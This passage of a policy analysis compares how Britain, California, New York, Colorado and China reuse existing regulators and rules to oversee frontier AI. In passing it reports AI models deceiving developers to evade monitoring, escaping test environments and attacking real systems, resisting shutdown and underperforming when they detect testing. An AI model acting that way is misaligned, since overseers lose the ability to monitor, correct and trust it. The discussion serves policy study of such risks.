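- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

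The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably have to fit the fourth part. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, but lawyers could argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI and how strong the episode was as evidence of catastrophic risk. A near miss that would interest any investigator might therefore never be reported to the emergency office. The British government's interest in near misses is an advantage if the final regulations reflect it.

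California's emergency office can't order a company to fix or withdraw a model. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by seeking penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. By the earlier test of adequate oversight, California has made it easier for officials to find out what developers are doing but has done much less to help them judge the danger or make developers change their behavior.

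The law doesn't set staffing levels or guarantee a budget for this work. It also exempts the reports from public records requests, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how many useful reports developers have sent, or whether anyone at the office could interpret them. The law sensibly lets the office accept reports made under a suitable federal rule instead, which would save developers from reporting the same incident twice.

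### New York's financial regulator

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill would have sent reports of safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency division. California also chose an emergency office to receive such reports. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill that December. The revised law puts a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

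The department was a less obvious choice than an emergency office, but it has more experience as a regulator. Its examiners regularly inspect companies that are reluctant to disclose their problems. Since 2017 it has required financial companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets for frontier developers. It also has experience with an unfamiliar technology, since it began licensing cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, though critics complained that the licensing was slow and drove companies out of the state.

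Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended borrowing from bank supervision to regulate AI developers as whole companies. New York went further and gave the job to a bank supervisor. Bank supervisors are used to checking whether a company's controls work, which is useful for overseeing AI developers too. But the rules for checking a loan book are well understood, and nobody has equally reliable ones for checking whether a model will sabotage its monitors.

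The new office can write regulations and will publish annual reports. Large developers must register with it and contribute to its costs. The department already charges the companies it supervises, so it can easily fund the office the same way. But fees don't guarantee expertise, and the law doesn't set a minimum number of technical staff.

Hochul's changes gave New York a stronger supervisor but weakened the bill's rules. The final law dropped the original version's ban on developers releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

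Developers' duties start on 1 January 2027, so the office has no record of supervision to judge yet. The first evidence of its quality will probably be the people it hires.

### How Colorado's discrimination law came apart

Colorado passed a broad law on discrimination by AI systems, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It resembled the Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised. Companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most companies using these systems would also have had to assess their effects each year, tell people about the AI and let them appeal bad decisions. The attorney general would have enforced the law.

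Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but said he had reservations, and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. An attempt to revise it failed in May 2025. Legislators took up the law again that August, in a special session on the state budget. Negotiators could not agree how to divide liability between the developers of AI tools and the businesses using them, so legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

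They replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new law, SB 26-189, is due to begin in January 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly assessments, but keeps notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance of human review. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool could still ask why, but the employer would no longer have to check in advance for a pattern of discrimination.

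The original law's main defender was its sponsor, state senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez. Labour groups and consumer advocates, including Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported it. Technology associations, business groups and investors said it would be costly and vague and would drive start-ups away. President Trump singled it out in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the case.

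Policy feedback helps explain why the law's defenders lost. The law had never been in force, so nobody had earned a living from it or won a case using it, while the businesses opposing it could already estimate its costs. Each delay gave those businesses more time to organise, while still nobody had experienced the law's benefits.

Opponents of Colorado's law mostly did not argue that the state should worry about catastrophic risk instead. Weakening the law also did not free a trained team to work on frontier models, because the state had never built one. Colorado's experience is discouraging for people who hope that dropping rules on bias will free money, staff or political effort for work on catastrophic risk.

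### What each government reused

The four cases differ most in how much working machinery existed before AI was added.

| Case | What it reused | What it had to create | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A bill in progress, with its reporting rules and regulators | A clause on AI, detailed regulations and a way to judge models | Still in Parliament |
| California | An emergency office's reporting line | Duties for developers, definitions of incidents and technical expertise | In force since January |
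| New York | A supervisory agency, with its routines and method of funding | A specialist office, rules for developers and technical expertise | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| Colorado | Nothing for frontier AI | Any frontier regime would have to start afresh | Discrimination law replaced by a weaker one |

All three governments that reused an older regulator or law are giving their officials express authority over AI. This should prevent the kind of dispute over an old statute's meaning that defeated the FDA's tobacco rules. None of the three is an example of an agency redirecting itself, because legislators had to act. They mostly added frontier work alongside the older tasks, which Mahoney and Thelen would call layering.

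Reuse seems to have saved time. SB 53 went from introduction to enforceable duties in about a year, compared with the 36 months that the hypothetical comparison assumed for a new body. But the 36 months covered the time to reach adequate oversight, and California has completed only the first part of that. Reusing reporting lines, legal routines and funding methods saved the time. All three jurisdictions still needed people who understood frontier models, and only Britain's government already employed a large team of them.

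Another, simpler reason the frontier laws survived and Colorado's did not is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly burden a few very large developers, whereas Colorado's law would have affected employers, lenders and landlords across the state. Developers still lobbied hard against the RAISE Act, but they could not get thousands of local businesses to join them.

In ordinary times, the new AI duties should disrupt little of these agencies' older work. A few incident reports a year would take little from California's wildfire response, and fees from AI developers should keep New York from paying for its new office out of its bank supervision budget. A large AI incident would make the older work harder to protect. For example, if one disabled part of California's power grid during a bad fire season, the state's emergency office would need the same duty officers for the outage and the fires.

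## China's content rules as a basis for frontier AI safety

The agencies in California and New York had never checked an AI model when legislators gave them duties over frontier AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has approved chatbots for public release since 2023, but it mainly checks what they say about politics and society. Its staff have spent years regulating AI for a purpose other than preventing catastrophe, so it is the nearest real counterpart to the hiring office.

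### The registry and the 2023 measures

In 2017 the Communist Party turned against news apps made by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because algorithms were deciding which stories people saw. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces China's first binding rules on algorithms to that dispute. The rules took effect in March 2022 and created the algorithm registry. A company must register any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, explain how it trained the algorithm and on what data, and assess the algorithm's security. The public can see a shortened version of the filing.

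Rules on deepfakes followed in November 2022, and measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Both required companies to file with the same registry. Article 17 of the 2023 measures also requires a company to complete a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Hogue-Spears points out in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the measures don't cover research or internal tools. Companies had filed 346 generative AI services by April 2025.

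### How a chatbot passes the assessment

The detailed tests come from technical standards. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first set, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a clear yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It lists the same 31 risks and sets much the same pass marks.

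A Shanghai company that wants to launch a chatbot first cleans its training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96 per cent must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content. Software then checks a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must pass.

Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update every month. Reviewers check the chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 of them, software checks another sample of the same size, and 90 per cent of the answers in each sample must be free of all 31 risks. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a further sample on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

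The 2024 document allowed a company to assess itself or hire an outside assessor, and required senior managers to sign any self-assessment report. The company files with the CAC's Shanghai office, which forwards the application to the central CAC for approval, according to *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.

Eight of the 31 risks come under "socialist core values", including inciting subversion and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discriminatory output, including discrimination by sex and age. The other 14 are mostly about business ethics, privacy, other personal rights and reliability. The first 17, which are political and social, each need at least 50 test questions, and the other 14 need at least 20 each. In a bank of 2,000 questions, political and social content therefore takes up at least 850, or 43 per cent, and could take up as much as 86 per cent.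 The questions that a chatbot must refuse need to cover only those 17 risks.

No risk on the list is specifically about biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. Officials could fit some of these dangers under a broad heading such as endangering national security, but the standard doesn't require them to.

### Whether Chinese regulators reuse their tools

Sheehan argued in 2023 that China was building "regulatory scaffolding". The government issues narrow rules one at a time, and each new rule can reuse tools from earlier ones. Officials also learn about AI by using those tools.

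The registry supports this argument well, since three successive regulations relied on it. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan) calls it a cornerstone of the whole regime. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that CAC officials had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies about them in 2022, but that after years of designing tests and reviewing the results, they understand the technology much better and enforce the rules more sensibly. This is Sheehan's judgement, without a measure of what officials knew before and after, but it is the best available sign that a regulator can gain general knowledge of AI while enforcing a narrow rule.

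In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) lists more recent uses of the same tools: labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots, and emerging safeguards for AI agents. The labels and companion rules still mostly concern what AI shows or tells people, but the work on agent safeguards comes closer to catastrophic risk. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

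The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, has also extended its tests from content to frontier risks. The safety benchmark it launched in 2024 covered content, attacks and applications. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reports that an update added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This suggests that testers who start with content can move on to other dangers, but companies don't have to pass the benchmark before releasing a model.

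### Catastrophic risk in the standards, frameworks and law

The 2024 technical document mentioned catastrophic risks. It told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter 4, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could meet every assessed requirement without acting on it. The 2025 national standard omits the passage from its requirements and risk list.

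TC260 has said much more in a series of non-binding frameworks, written under the CAC's guidance. In the first, published in September 2024, it accepted that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. It also graded systems by intelligence and scale of use, and recommended "circuit breakers" under human authority. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found growing concern in Framework 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models.

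TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) draws on recent incidents to describe models that resist shutdown, perform worse on purpose when they notice they are being tested, or break out of a test environment and attack real systems. It calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk, though the same passage makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, and its new clause on AI mainly commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. The clause doesn't specifically require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

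In November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment, along with faster legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable or finished rules in the reports. Later that month an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

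| Document | Legal force | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Registry rules and 2023 measures | Binding | Nothing specific |
| 2025 national standard | Formally a recommendation, but meant to support filings | No specific tests |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | A general commitment by the state to monitor AI risks |
| Frameworks of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Detailed accounts of loss of control and suggested responses |
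| Guidelines on agents, 2026 | Guidance | Ways to detect and stop improper behaviour |
| Life-cycle safety standards | Announced in November 2026 | Still to come |
| *Qiushi* article | Opinion | A warning about human survival |

The documents that discuss catastrophe in most detail are generally the least binding on companies. Even the national standard may be hard to enforce. CSET analysts, in a note on their translation of it, doubt that officials can make companies follow its stricter parts while those companies race to release new models.

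### What would carry over to frontier models

Hogue-Spears makes the fullest case for reusing the content rules, arguing that officials could extend the assessment from content to capabilities without a new legal theory. They would still need new standards for what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file. Developers could disclose advanced hacking and autonomous abilities in the existing filing, and face tighter checks after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools.

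The case for using China's content rules as a basis for frontier AI safety is convincing for the legal powers and information channels. Companies already expect to file evidence and wait for approval, and officials can easily summon the leading developers. In the summer of 2026, for example, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

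However, the 2023 measures apply only when a company offers a service to the public, so they would not cover a model that attacked another company during an internal test, as OpenAI's models did in July. The EU's AI Act may have the same gap. China's leading developers also publish the weights of many models, and a condition on a company's own chatbot does little to control copies that others have downloaded.

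Some testing skills would carry over too. A test of whether a chatbot refuses to praise separatism has much the same form as a test of whether it refuses to explain how to make a pathogen. The pass mark would have to be much higher, though, because a 5 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for help with weapons. If every rewording of a dangerous request had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

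Testing for loss of control requires different methods. Testers have to give a model tools and a long task, watch what it does, and allow for the possibility that it is behaving well because it has detected the test. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Questions about subversion or age discrimination would not have revealed that ability.

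Most people in China who can do such work are outside the CAC. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for frontier risks in 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a new association for work on these risks. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority can't evaluate frontier models, and those with the expertise often lack authority.

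The CAC could consult these experts through the standards committee. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tsinghua University and dozens of other organisations helped draft the 2025 standard. Involving them quickly brings in knowledge that officials lack, but it also lets companies influence how hard their own tests will be.

### Whether content will stay first

The CAC's main skill is controlling online content, which is a reason to expect it to keep putting content first. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the same expectation, because forbidden answers are easier to count than averted disasters. The 2025 standard is also consistent with it, since the drafters dropped the passage on long-term risks instead of turning it into a test, perhaps because they thought the subject belonged in the frameworks. On 24 November 2026, the common risks of generative AI that the standards regulator named were still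 deepfakes and model "poisoning", according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

In 2023, Sheehan concluded instead that the CAC might lose its leading role as regulation moved beyond content. Another ministry could then make frontier safety a priority, but it would benefit from the CAC's filings only if it had access to them.

The main reply to the pessimists is that China's central leadership can change an agency's priorities faster than most governments can, because few courts or legislators can block it. China's generative AI measures took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, much faster than the EU's frontier rules. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) offers climate change as a precedent. Chinese policymakers came to see it as a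 real problem after a turning point in the late 2000s, and Chan thinks they could come to see AI safety the same way if they regard it as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand.

But the speed of the 2023 measures shows only that the government can act fast on problems it already cares about. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find warnings of AI doom remote and Western. Officials may expect to deal with a rogue system by unplugging it and cutting off the internet. Leaders who believe that have little reason to change the CAC's priorities. They might also direct new effort at foreign models. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models threatened China's critical infrastructure.

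An order from China's leaders would not give the CAC the testers it lacks. The FBI was slow to learn intelligence work even with strong support from presidents. China could move faster because it already has skilled testers in other institutions. The clearest sign that it had begun to use its content rules for frontier AI safety would be a revised standard requiring companies to test for dangerous capabilities and meet a pass mark before the CAC accepted their filings.
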